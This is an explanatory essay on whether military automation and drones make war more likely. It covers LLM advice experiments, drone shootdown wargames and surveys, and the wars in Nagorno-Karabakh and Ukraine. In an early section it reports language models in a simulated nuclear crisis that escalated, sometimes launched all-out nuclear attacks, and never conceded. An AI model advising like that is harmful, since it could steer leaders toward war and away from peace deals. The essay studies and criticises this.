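Machines could also affect the decision to fight by advising the people who make it. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish automated self-defence, in which a machine's own response starts a war, from decision support, in which software predicts or recommends and a person decides. They expect existing AI to contribute directly to governments' decisions about war very soon.

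Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested whether a language model would recommend an invasion. He wrote five stories in which a nuclear-armed power considers using force. They resembled recent or feared wars, such as an invasion of a neighbour that wants to join a rival alliance. He varied seven details in each story, with two options for each detail, which made 128 versions per story and 640 in all. He gave each version to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

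The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. The table shows how much each detail changed the score.

| Change in the story | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support is 65 percent, not 25 | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory is at least 70 percent, not at most 30 | +22.9 |
| Condemnation abroad is universal, not limited | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 of the invader's soldiers die in the first month, not at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
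| The economy loses at least 5 percent of GDP, not at most 2 | −6.5 |
| At least 10,000 civilians die, not at most 5,000 | −5.7 |
| The window of opportunity is closing soon | +1.1 |

Saving 9,000 soldiers a month therefore changed the model's score only about a third as much as a large improvement in the odds of victory did. Surveys of the public similarly found that the weapon that spared soldiers made only a modest difference. But the comparison between soldiers saved and odds of victory depends on the values Chupilkin chose, and a rise in the chance of victory from 45 to 55 percent would presumably have mattered much less. The closing window barely affected the score, which is mildly reassuring about haste, although the story did not include an imminent enemy attack.

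The wording also casts doubt on the scores. Every version ended by asking whether to order an invasion of Country B, including a story in which B was a friendly island that had asked for help. That story got the highest average score, 43.4. The model was presumably answering a more sensible question than the one it was given, so its scores may not measure anything precisely.

The differences between models were larger than the effect of any detail in the story. The average score for the story about the neighbour and the rival alliance ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also gave invasion a lower score when victory was more likely. Chupilkin emphasises how similar the models' reasons were, and high domestic support raised the score for all of them. But a government that replaced one model with another could receive very different advice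 about the same crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis. Threats provoked escalation more often than they won concessions, and the conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure.

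The last result matters most for the bargaining model, because peace usually requires somebody to concede something. If both governments relied on advisers that never recommended concessions, they could miss deals that each preferred to war. But the experiment is weak evidence about how states behave. Real governments do back down, as the Soviet Union did over Cuba in 1962, so a model that never does is a poor stand-in for one. The model may also behave differently when real lives depend on its answer.

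In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts and language models more directly by putting both through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much but also differed significantly.

A model's choices show what advice a leader might get, but they affect the chance of war only if the leader asks for that advice and follows it. Erskine and Miller worry about leaders following it, because people tend to accept what a computer recommends, which researchers call automation bias. They think this bias gets stronger when software writes like a person, and that leaders may use the software to avoid responsibility. Faster decisions would probably make this worse, since a leader with ten minutes has less time to question a recommendation than one with ten days.

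### Slowing the machines down

Many proposed remedies require a person to approve an attack. A person overseeing a swarm can doubt the machine, as duty officers did during the Cold War false alarms, but needs time and a reason to do so. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, although crews were supervising the batteries. Leys notes that the crews had learned in training to trust the software.

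Requiring human approval also slows a state down, so it has reason to require it only if its rival does too. Checking whether a rival does is very hard. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may depend on one checkbox in a program, which an army could change back within minutes of an inspection. They propose that every weapon carry a "glass box", a secure record of what its sensors detected and what its operators ordered, which investigators could examine after a suspicious attack.

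Such records would help two governments establish that a clash was an accident, but they might arrive too late or be destroyed. In Leys's ceasefire story, the first clash destroys both machines along with their logs. Altmann and Sauer favour a binding ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human involvement. They considered a narrower deal, in which the leading states would keep swarms apart and exclude nuclear forces as targets, but doubted that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of capability.

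Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of exercises and rules for ships that meet at sea, are meant to keep innocent acts from being mistaken for hostile ones. In the first-strike example, A waits if it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B is about to attack, and attacks if it thinks there is a 20 percent chance. A phone call that lowers A's estimate from 20 percent to 5 percent prevents a war without changing anyone's weapons.

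The usual model for an agreement on autonomous systems is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Keeping forces apart would by itself give people more time to check a warning. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 20 minutes to cover 60 kilometres, which is about as long as people had to check a Cold War missile warning.

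None of this removes the reward for striking first, because a leader with full control of every weapon can still choose to strike. Basing forces differently, such as by spreading out and sheltering aircraft, can reduce that reward. If both sides did this and the first-strike advantage fell from 0.15 to 0.05, the two states could settle again even when war cost each only 0.05.

### What Washington and Beijing said

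Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In describing the agreement, Bessent first said that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which covers far less.

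China's written account doesn't contain either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

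The two countries have put a narrower commitment in writing before. In November 2024 the White House said that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary included the same point, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration with a similar message at a summit in Seoul, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Beijing seems able to accept such language in some settings, so its absence in 2026 may mean the leaders agreed on less than Bessent suggested.

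Even a written promise might mean different things to each side. China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can oversee it or shut it off, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. A swarm that picks its own targets but has an off switch would not count. The United States does not define its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment."

Bessent's narrower version would do little to prevent a flash war, since two patrolling swarms could start shooting at each other without anyone launching a major operation. It would stop a machine from ordering an invasion, but no government is known to want a machine to do that. His broader version could do more if it applied to single shots and each side could verify that the other was complying.

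China and the United States are also doing more practical work on crisis communication. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list from a summit in September, includes a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

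Officers met again in Shanghai later that month to review the existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China Military Online's short account of the meeting, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), doesn't mention uncrewed or autonomous craft. The memorandum could help in the hour after a clash, when each government has to judge whether the other intended it. Tserkovny (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post* in the Russian magazine *Profil*, reported that talks on it were moving slowly in mid-November because of disagreements within the American administration.

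## What happens when a drone is shot down

A clash over a disputed strait is easier to settle when it destroys only machines, because no one has died and neither government holds the other's prisoners. States have shot down each other's drones many times since 2015, and few of these incidents escalated. Some researchers therefore expect automation to make states more likely to use force but less likely to escalate. On this view, its effect on the likelihood of war depends on which change is larger.

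### Why a lost machine may provoke less

Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist and US Air Force reserve officer, has developed this claim in the most detail. He starts by asking why a government that has just lost an aircraft would hit back. It does so partly to weaken the forces that fired, so that they can't do it again, and to show that attacks will be punished. Governments usually match the response to the harm, because a larger response could provoke a larger reply. Losing a drone is a small harm, so it justifies only a small response.

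Anger over a death makes people want revenge and accept more risk to get it, but losing a drone causes little anger. A government can also pretend that nothing happened, which is hard when a rival is holding its pilot. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation describes how the United States generally refused to acknowledge drones it lost to communist states during the Cold War, even after those states paraded the wreckage through their capitals. By contrast, when North Korea shot down a crewed reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, Washington mobilised a large force.

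The Soviet Union's capture of the American pilot Gary Powers in 1960 led to the cancellation of a summit between Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the downed aircraft had been a drone.

By the same reasoning, clashes should become more common. A government will send drones to places where it wouldn't risk a pilot, and its rival, expecting a mild response, will shoot at them more readily.

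### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019), written for a general audience, describes wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response for its commander.

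The crisis involved two fictional states in Central Asia. Dakastan, an American ally, was in a dispute with its neighbour Katunia over a border region. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft inside Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three received the same scenario, except that the aircraft was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed plane, and its four crew members had died.

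None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike:

- One moved future flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia.
- One planned to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions and give later drones a fighter escort.
- One chose a formal protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight.
- One chose a show of force. It had first agreed to destroy the missile site, then backed down for fear of escalation.

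All three teams that lost a crew planned strikes, and two sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. One team chose to strike aircraft hangars, another chose a missile site, and the third planned to attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of the recovery.

The players' moods also differed. Those who had lost a drone joked about the loss, and one asked where to "bury the survivors". An army colonel whose team had lost a crew in the game said that "the gloves are off". But most of the discussion in both sets of games was practical. The drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would make the United States look weak.

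Seven games are too few for most statistical tests, but a simple calculation shows how likely such a clean split would be by luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have planned strikes anyway, the chance that the random draw put exactly those three in the crewed games is 1 in 35. The third team's plan was conditional, though, and the dissertation says the team held off on punitive strikes. If only the other two teams count, the chance that both were drawn into crewed games is 1 in 7. The result is suggestive, and most of its value lies in the players' reasoning.

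Unlike the drone games, the crewed games involved both a crewed aircraft and four deaths. To separate their effects, Lin-Greenberg gave 158 American officers a similar story and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

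The dissertation gives percentages for 78 officers of middle rank, who read about either a U-2 spy plane or a Global Hawk drone.

| What the officers read | Limited airstrike | Show of force | Sanctions, protest or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot died | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| The rival captured the pilot | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| US forces rescued the pilot | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| The aircraft was a drone | 21% | 16% | 63% |

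The difference between the dead-pilot and drone groups is large. The difference between the rescued-pilot and drone groups is much less certain, because each had only about 20 officers. For airstrikes, the difference is six officers against four.

A parallel survey of 1,609 members of the American public is more informative on this point. On a scale from 1 (no action) to 5 (an airstrike), the average response was about 3.5 when the pilot died, 3.2 when US forces rescued the pilot and 2.6 when the aircraft was a drone. About 70 percent of the gap between a dead pilot and a drone therefore remained when the pilot was rescued. People seem to object to a rival shooting at their pilots even when the pilots survive.

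### Readier to shoot

The prediction that rivals will shoot more freely at drones also has support. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reported a survey for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Respondents imagined that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. Half answered three questions about drones, and the other half the same questions about crewed aircraft. The table shows how many of the 259 Americans recruited online approved of each action.

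| Proposed action | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send aircraft into the disputed territory, with a 50% chance of losing them | 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the rival's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the rival's next one, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

The figures for sending aircraft are doubtful. CNAS describes the gap on shooting as much smaller than the gap on sending, and that description and these numbers can't both be right. The other two rows are clear enough.

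CNAS also surveyed 656 people interested in military affairs, nearly half of whom had served in the armed forces, and their answers followed the same pattern. But respondents with military service were more willing than the others to retaliate for a downed drone, perhaps because they saw the attack itself as hostile.

In another of Lin-Greenberg's surveys, officers read that an armed aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and ignoring radio calls. Fifty-one percent would shoot it down if it was a drone, and 10 percent if it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet. When he ran this kind of intrusion as a wargame, teams facing the jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, defecting or unable to use the radio. Teams facing the drone were quicker to assume hostile intent, and one of these teams skipped warning shots because nobody on board would see them.

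A drone's owner may therefore lose more aircraft even if it behaves no differently, and a drone that strays or malfunctions is less likely to get home. The owner's restraint then matters more, because it has to show restraint more often.

### Shootdowns between states

On 16 October 2015, Turkish jets shot down a drone near the Syrian border. The United States suspected that it was Russian, but Russia's defence ministry said all its drones were operating as planned, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey shoots down drone near Syria, US suspects Russian origin*. Russia took no visible action.

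On 24 November two Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 jet near the same border, and one of its two crew members died. Turkey said it had issued ten warnings in five minutes, while Russia said the jet had never left Syria. Vladimir Putin called the attack a "stab in the back" and promised "significant consequences" (MPR News, *Turkey says it shot down Russian warplane near border with Syria*, 2015). Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, and imposed sanctions.

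The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the American information about the drone was preliminary and Russia never admitted losing one, so it had no official reason to retaliate. Russia's failure to admit a loss partly supports Lin-Greenberg, because Moscow could hardly have denied losing the jet. *Turkey Shoots Down Russian Jet Supporting Syrian Regime Offensive* (Cafarella, Kozak and colleagues, 2015) reports that Syrian rebels had released a video that they said showed the dead pilot. But Russia's response to the pilot's death also stopped well short of war with Turkey. Shootdowns outside wartime seldom lead to war even when people die, so drones can't reduce that risk by much.

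In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. The United States said the drone was in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran said it was over Iran. Donald Trump said a person on board "would have made a big, big difference", according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). He still ordered strikes on three Iranian sites. He called them off shortly before they were due to begin, after hearing that about 150 people would probably die, according to MPR News' *Trump says he called off strike on Iran* (2019). He said this would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

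The outcome only narrowly fits the argument for restraint, because the loss of a machine nearly led to an attack that could have killed 150 people. Trump cited Iranian deaths as his reason for calling off the strike, so he might have gone ahead with one expected to kill far fewer people.

By 2026 European governments treated shooting down drones as fairly routine. NATO jets shot down drones over Estonia in May and Latvia in June (Hürriyet Daily News, *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia*, 2026). A Romanian F-16 shot one down in July (The News International, *Romanian F-16 fighter jet shoots down drone over its airspace*, 2026), and Italian jets shot down another over Lithuania in September (ABC News, *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace*, 2026). By contrast, when NATO aircraft intercepted three Russian fighters over Estonia in September 2025, they did not try to shoot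 them down.

These cases are weak evidence of restraint between rivals, because some of the drones were strays. The one over Estonia was Ukrainian, and Latvia's military said Russian electronic warfare had sent the other one into Latvian airspace. Ukraine had no reason to retaliate against a friendly country for shooting down a stray drone.

In a contrasting case from June 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American Apache helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers saved both crew members. The United States said an Iranian drone had hit it. American aircraft struck Iranian targets within about a day, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Responds To Downing Of Helicopter With 'Very Powerful' Strikes*. Iran denied launching any drones that day and fired at American bases in Kuwait, Bahrain and Jordan, according to Népszava's *Az Egyesült Államok iráni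 célpontokat támadott, Irán válaszul öbölmenti országokat lőtt* (2026).

The United States retaliated even though nobody had died, which resembles the survey answers about rescued pilots. The comparison with 2019 is loose because the two countries were already at war. But the incident shows a limit of the argument, which is about attacks on drones. If the American account is right, this exchange began when a drone hit an aircraft with people in it.

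### Adding up small clashes

The CNAS percentages allow a rough estimate of how the two effects combine, if we treat them as the chances that governments would act. A crewed aircraft sent into disputed territory would have a 45 percent chance of being attacked, and its owner would then have a 64 percent chance of retaliating, so the overall chance of retaliation would be 29 percent. For a drone, the figures are 72 and 23 percent, or about 17 percent overall. Each drone flight would be less likely to lead to retaliation, but there would be more retaliation in total if having drones led a government to fly more than 1.7 times as many missions.

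The figure of 1.7 means little by itself, because approval in a survey isn't a probability. But drones are cheap and put no crew at risk, so a government could easily fly several times as many missions with them as with crewed aircraft. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare* says drones are now in constant use along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan.

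Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar crewed ones. He adds that this doesn't mean drones prevent war, and warns of a moral hazard in which leaders who expect to lose less by using force will use it more often. He calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic".

In a review of the book, Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a judgment about overall violence. The book bases policy advice about whole conflicts on evidence about single incidents. Alnajar also notes that Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones narrow the bargaining range. Mild responses to shootdowns don't widen it again, so they do little to prevent wars caused by disagreement about strength or by shifting power.

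Most participants in these studies were American, but CNAS also surveyed 263 people in India, with worrying results. The Indians were somewhat more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and somewhat more willing to retaliate for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were also much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for a drone. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Indians are more used to cross-border fighting. The online sample was small, but if this explanation is right, restraint after a drone is shot down is weakest among rivals that already clash often.

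The United States was also much stronger than Katunia and could treat a Predator as nearly disposable. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with a small fleet.

### Retaliation somewhere else

Counting only direct responses to a drone attack may miss violence that the attack causes elsewhere. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, studied the American drone campaign against militants in Pakistan and found that strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities, and didn't reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism. They argue that the strikes drove militants into cities, where the militants didn't know the ground and the government was stronger, so they attacked civilians instead.

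*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, a more favourable study of the American drone programme in Pakistan, links the programme to nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, where there had been about 21. Much of the reduction came from militants changing their behaviour because they expected strikes. Both findings could be true if some of the violence moved from the areas under surveillance to the cities.

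This evidence applies only partly to rival states. Pakistan's militants moved because drones were hunting them in their hideouts, whereas a government has an army, a capital and territory to defend. It can also retaliate directly against the other state's forces or negotiate an end to the fighting. Rival states may still look for easier targets, however. After losing its jet in 2015, Russia put pressure on Turkey by imposing sanctions and attacking Turkish-backed rebels. A state that can't match its rival's drones over a strait might similarly attack merchant ships or the rival's allies. This is close to Gartzke's earlier argument that the losing side in a war of machines will look for people to attack, but we can't tell from the Pakistani campaign how often states would do so.

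### When machines are the main force

Lin-Greenberg's players lost one reconnaissance drone, which made no difference to America's chance of winning a war. In a largely automated force, machines would provide most of a state's strength. If B destroyed 190 of A's 950 drones in the strait, nobody would die, but A would be much weaker. A's government would have little reason for revenge and a strong reason to hit back before it lost more. The calm response to a lost drone may therefore depend partly on drones being a minor part of the force.

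The loss of an autonomous drone should cause as little anger as the loss of a remotely piloted one, since neither has a crew. But a government attacked by an autonomous drone may not know whether anyone ordered the attack, as in Leys's imagined crisis over the Turkish jet. Lin-Greenberg's games used only remotely piloted drones, and he says the effect of greater autonomy is still an open question.

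His games also began with a single shootdown in a crisis, before either side had decided to go to war. The political scientist Jason Lyall has suggested that drones could make frozen conflicts easier to escalate, because cheap drones working alongside ordinary forces help a state threaten punishment. In that case a government chooses a larger fight because it expects drones to help it win, and restraint after losing one drone would do little to prevent it.

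## Wars fought with drones since 2020

The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh fits Lyall's suggestion that drones make frozen conflicts easier to escalate. A ceasefire had mostly held there since 1994. Other states recognise the region as part of Azerbaijan, but Armenian forces controlled it and seven districts around it. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. It had recaptured much of this land by 10 November, when Armenia agreed to give up more under a new ceasefire.

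### Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, remotely piloted aircraft that carry small guided bombs, and Israeli loitering munitions such as the Harop. These weapons destroyed Armenian air defences, tanks and artillery, and Azerbaijan's defence ministry published footage of the strikes.

Although Azerbaijan had much better drones, it lost about 2,900 soldiers in the 44-day Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020, while the Armenian side lost about 3,800. Relative to population, Azerbaijan's losses were like the United States losing some 95,000 soldiers in six weeks. The war effectively ended when Azerbaijani infantry took the hilltop town of Shusha after approaching on foot through wooded hills. Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied this war and those in Libya and Syria, and concluded in 2022 that drones need support from other forces and don't eliminate close combat.

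Drones probably made Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, more confident of winning. He bought the TB2s in 2020, the year they destroyed Russian-made air defences and armour in Syria and Libya, and Armenia relied on similar equipment. But he had other reasons to attack. Peace talks had gone nowhere. Border clashes in July killed an Azerbaijani general, and crowds in Baku called for war. Turkey openly backed Azerbaijan, while Russia's treaty with Armenia didn't oblige it to defend land outside Armenia's borders. Aliyev had threatened to take Nagorno-Karabakh by force long before he had any TB2s. Drones may help explain why the war came in 2020, but not the dispute or his readiness to fight over it.

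In the bargaining model, a stronger Azerbaijan should have got better terms without a war. But Armenia would have had to give up districts it had held for a quarter of a century because of weapons it had barely faced, and the two sides may have disagreed about who would win. If Azerbaijan put its own chance of winning at 0.7 and Armenia put Azerbaijan's chance at 0.4, no settlement could have satisfied both unless their combined losses from war were worth at least 0.3 of the stake. The events of September 2023 fit this explanation. Azerbaijan attacked the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Armenian forces surrendered within about a day. By then both sides knew how a war would go, though a long blockade had also weakened the defenders.

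### Russia and Ukraine

Drones had little to do with Russia's decision to invade Ukraine on 24 February 2022. According to CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), Vladimir Putin mainly wanted to bring Ukraine back under Russian control, by conquest or by installing an ally in Kyiv. He sent tanks, missiles and airborne troops, apparently expecting a short war. Ukraine's drones may have added slightly to his grievances, since the Kremlin protested in October 2021 when Ukraine fired on Russian-backed forces in Donbas with a TB2 drone. But Ukraine's drone fleet was far too small to threaten a large shift in power.

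The war in Ukraine became the largest test so far of whether using machines in combat reduces soldiers' deaths. Estimates of the dead vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026), by the Russian outlet Mediazona, lists soldiers by name from obituaries, relatives' posts and official statements. In November 2026 hackers gave journalists death records from Russia's state statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) used these records to count at least 490,000 registered military deaths, then allowed for deaths that officials had not yet registered.

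| Basis of the estimate | Date reached | Russian soldiers killed | Ukrainian soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from public sources | November 2026 | 286,000 | |
| Leaked death registrations | September 2026 | at least 490,000 | |
| Registrations plus an allowance for delays | September 2026 | about 700,000 | |
| CSIS estimate | June 2026 | 400,000–450,000 | 125,000–150,000 |

Three months of fighting can't explain the gap between CSIS's figure and 700,000. CSIS put all Russian casualties, including the wounded, at 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026, so even if all of them had died, the death toll would have risen by only about 100,000. The leaked records seem more reliable because they are based on individual deaths and Mediazona checked them against its list of names, court rulings and inheritance records. If 700,000 is right, either CSIS's total of 1.4 million Russian casualties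 is too low or about half of those casualties were deaths.

The Ukrainian figures are less certain. In January, Meduza (2026) criticised an earlier CSIS estimate for not drawing on public lists of Ukrainian losses. One list, from the UALosses project, then included 87,000 soldiers killed and 85,900 missing. If most of the missing are dead, Ukraine's losses exceed the CSIS range.

Drones cause most of these casualties. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2025) put their share of Russian casualties at 70 to 80 percent. Latvian intelligence gave the same range for both armies, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Later figures are higher. CSIS cites estimates of over 90 percent for Russian casualties, and Euromaidan Press' *96% of Russia's record March casualties were caused by drones* (2026), a report on British arms supplies, gives 96 percent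 for March 2026. Much of this data probably comes from Ukraine and governments that support it. Drones also film their own attacks, which makes their victims easier to count than those of mines or shells. Even so, the true share is unlikely to be well below two thirds.

These percentages show what kills soldiers, but not whether fewer soldiers are in danger. Artillery did most of the killing earlier in the war, and drones now do much of it. Drones can now find a Russian infantryman crossing open ground almost anywhere in a zone 20 to 40 kilometres deep. Hundreds of thousands of men were still fighting in the war after four years.

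### Soldiers behind the machines

Russia's deployed force stayed at around 712,000 people, according to British figures that RBC-Ukraine reported in early 2026. Ukraine's armed forces have roughly a million, many of whom now work with drones. The American Prospect reports that putting a single attack drone into position takes a trained team of three or four soldiers. The teams work only a few kilometres behind the infantry, and in some sectors they die in higher numbers than the infantry do. Russia has a specialised unit, Rubikon, that hunts drone teams.

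Some evidence points the other way. Trench Art, a newsletter, recounts a visit to the front by the analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman, who found as few as six Ukrainian infantrymen per kilometre in some sectors, where several hundred would normally hold the line. The infantry there largely spot targets for the drones. However, Ukraine's combat brigades are about 100,000 trained infantrymen short. Drones have let Ukraine hold the front with too few men, and nobody knows how thinly it would have manned the line with enough of them.

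Ground robots replace soldiers more directly, because a robot that carries ammunition to a trench makes a trip that a soldier would otherwise make. Ukraine's robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps told Reuters that he planned to replace about a third of the corps's front-line fighters with robots by the end of the year (*50 тисяч місій за пів року*, InternetUA, 2026).

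Robots have been less successful at fighting. In late 2025 the same corps used a single machine-gun robot to hold a position for 45 days. One of its officers said, "Robots do not bleed." But the robot needed maintenance and more ammunition every 48 hours, and the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* argues that drones can't replace infantry. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes another operation, in which Russian drones defeated the robots' attack. Axe thinks a later attempt might get through, since Ukraine is building such robots by the tens of thousands.

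The best evidence that drones can reduce losses for the side that uses them well is the casualty ratio in Ukraine. For much of the war, Russia suffered between two and three casualties for each Ukrainian one. CSIS estimates that the ratio rose to nearly eight to one in the first half of 2026 and attributes the rise largely to Ukraine's drones. If Russia suffers 32,000 casualties a month, Ukraine would suffer 12,800 at a ratio of 2.5 to one and 4,000 at eight to one.

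The ratio is shaky, however, because it compares two periods, and CSIS probably revised its older figures between its January and July publications. Its estimate of total Ukrainian casualties rose by 25,000 between the two, or about 4,000 a month, but the lower end of its estimate of Ukrainian deaths also rose by 25,000, and nearly all the new casualties can't have been deaths. Russia was also the attacker for most of this time, and its commanders sent small groups of poorly trained men forward to draw fire. Against such tactics, a defender with trenches, mines and artillery would lose fewer soldiers than the attacker even with fewer drones.

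So far, drones have mostly added a new way to kill soldiers in armies that remain very large. This contradicts the premise that automated combat already causes few deaths. That may change, because Ukraine's recent losses and its growing use of ground robots both suggest that a well-equipped defender can start to save lives.

Russia's conduct also raises doubts about how much such savings would matter to some leaders. Putin has kept fighting despite the worst losses of any major power since the Second World War. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau (2026) describes a Kremlin elite that is isolated, hears few critical voices and increasingly believes its own propaganda. Expecting fewer deaths would probably have changed little about Putin's decision to invade in 2022, since he has accepted hundreds of thousands of them and may not get honest reports about them.

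Robots could prolong Russia's war in Ukraine. In 2026 Russia recruited about 27,000 men a month, fewer than it lost, and robots that did the work of 5,000 men a month would close much of that gap. Drones also prolong the war by making it hard for either side to win. Recent Russian offensives advanced 50 to 90 metres a day, compared with 3,000 metres or more in the opening weeks of the 2022 invasion. Latvian intelligence also judges that drones reduce the chance of a breakthrough by either army.

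Russia and Ukraine had been at war for almost five years when American, European and Ukrainian officials met in early December 2026 to prepare for peace talks with Russia (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). A stalemate could make a settlement easier to find, since both governments have now learned a lot about each other's strength. But that knowledge evidently doesn't produce a deal quickly when one side wants to control the other's government and neither trusts the other to keep its promises.

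### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall as it approached a gas station, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage judged that onboard software had been choosing the target, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

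Russian operators had apparently programmed a drone to fly to a gas station and, once close, select the exact point to hit. This was most likely the propane tanks, because its software was trained to recognise them. In ordinary Russian and Ukrainian drones that use AI, an operator selects the target and software takes over only for the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link.

Several findings support the investigators' account:

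- The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled them.
- None of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report.
- Inside the drones was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed that the Times's photographs showed one.
- The computer had no encryption, so investigators could read the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code that listed the kinds of objects it should attack.

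The code is the most important evidence because only it can show whether a drone picks its own target or follows a map. A drone without an antenna might be flying to coordinates entered beforehand, and its small computer might only be matching the ground below to stored images. The Times relied on Ukrainian officials for what the code contained. Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story, although a great deal of physical evidence is consistent with it. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, but, as Meduza notes, the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

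It is also unclear which target the software selected that day, because the drone crashed into a wall. It may have been heading for a propane tank or have gone off course. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality", which makes it sound less independent than the newspaper's headline does.

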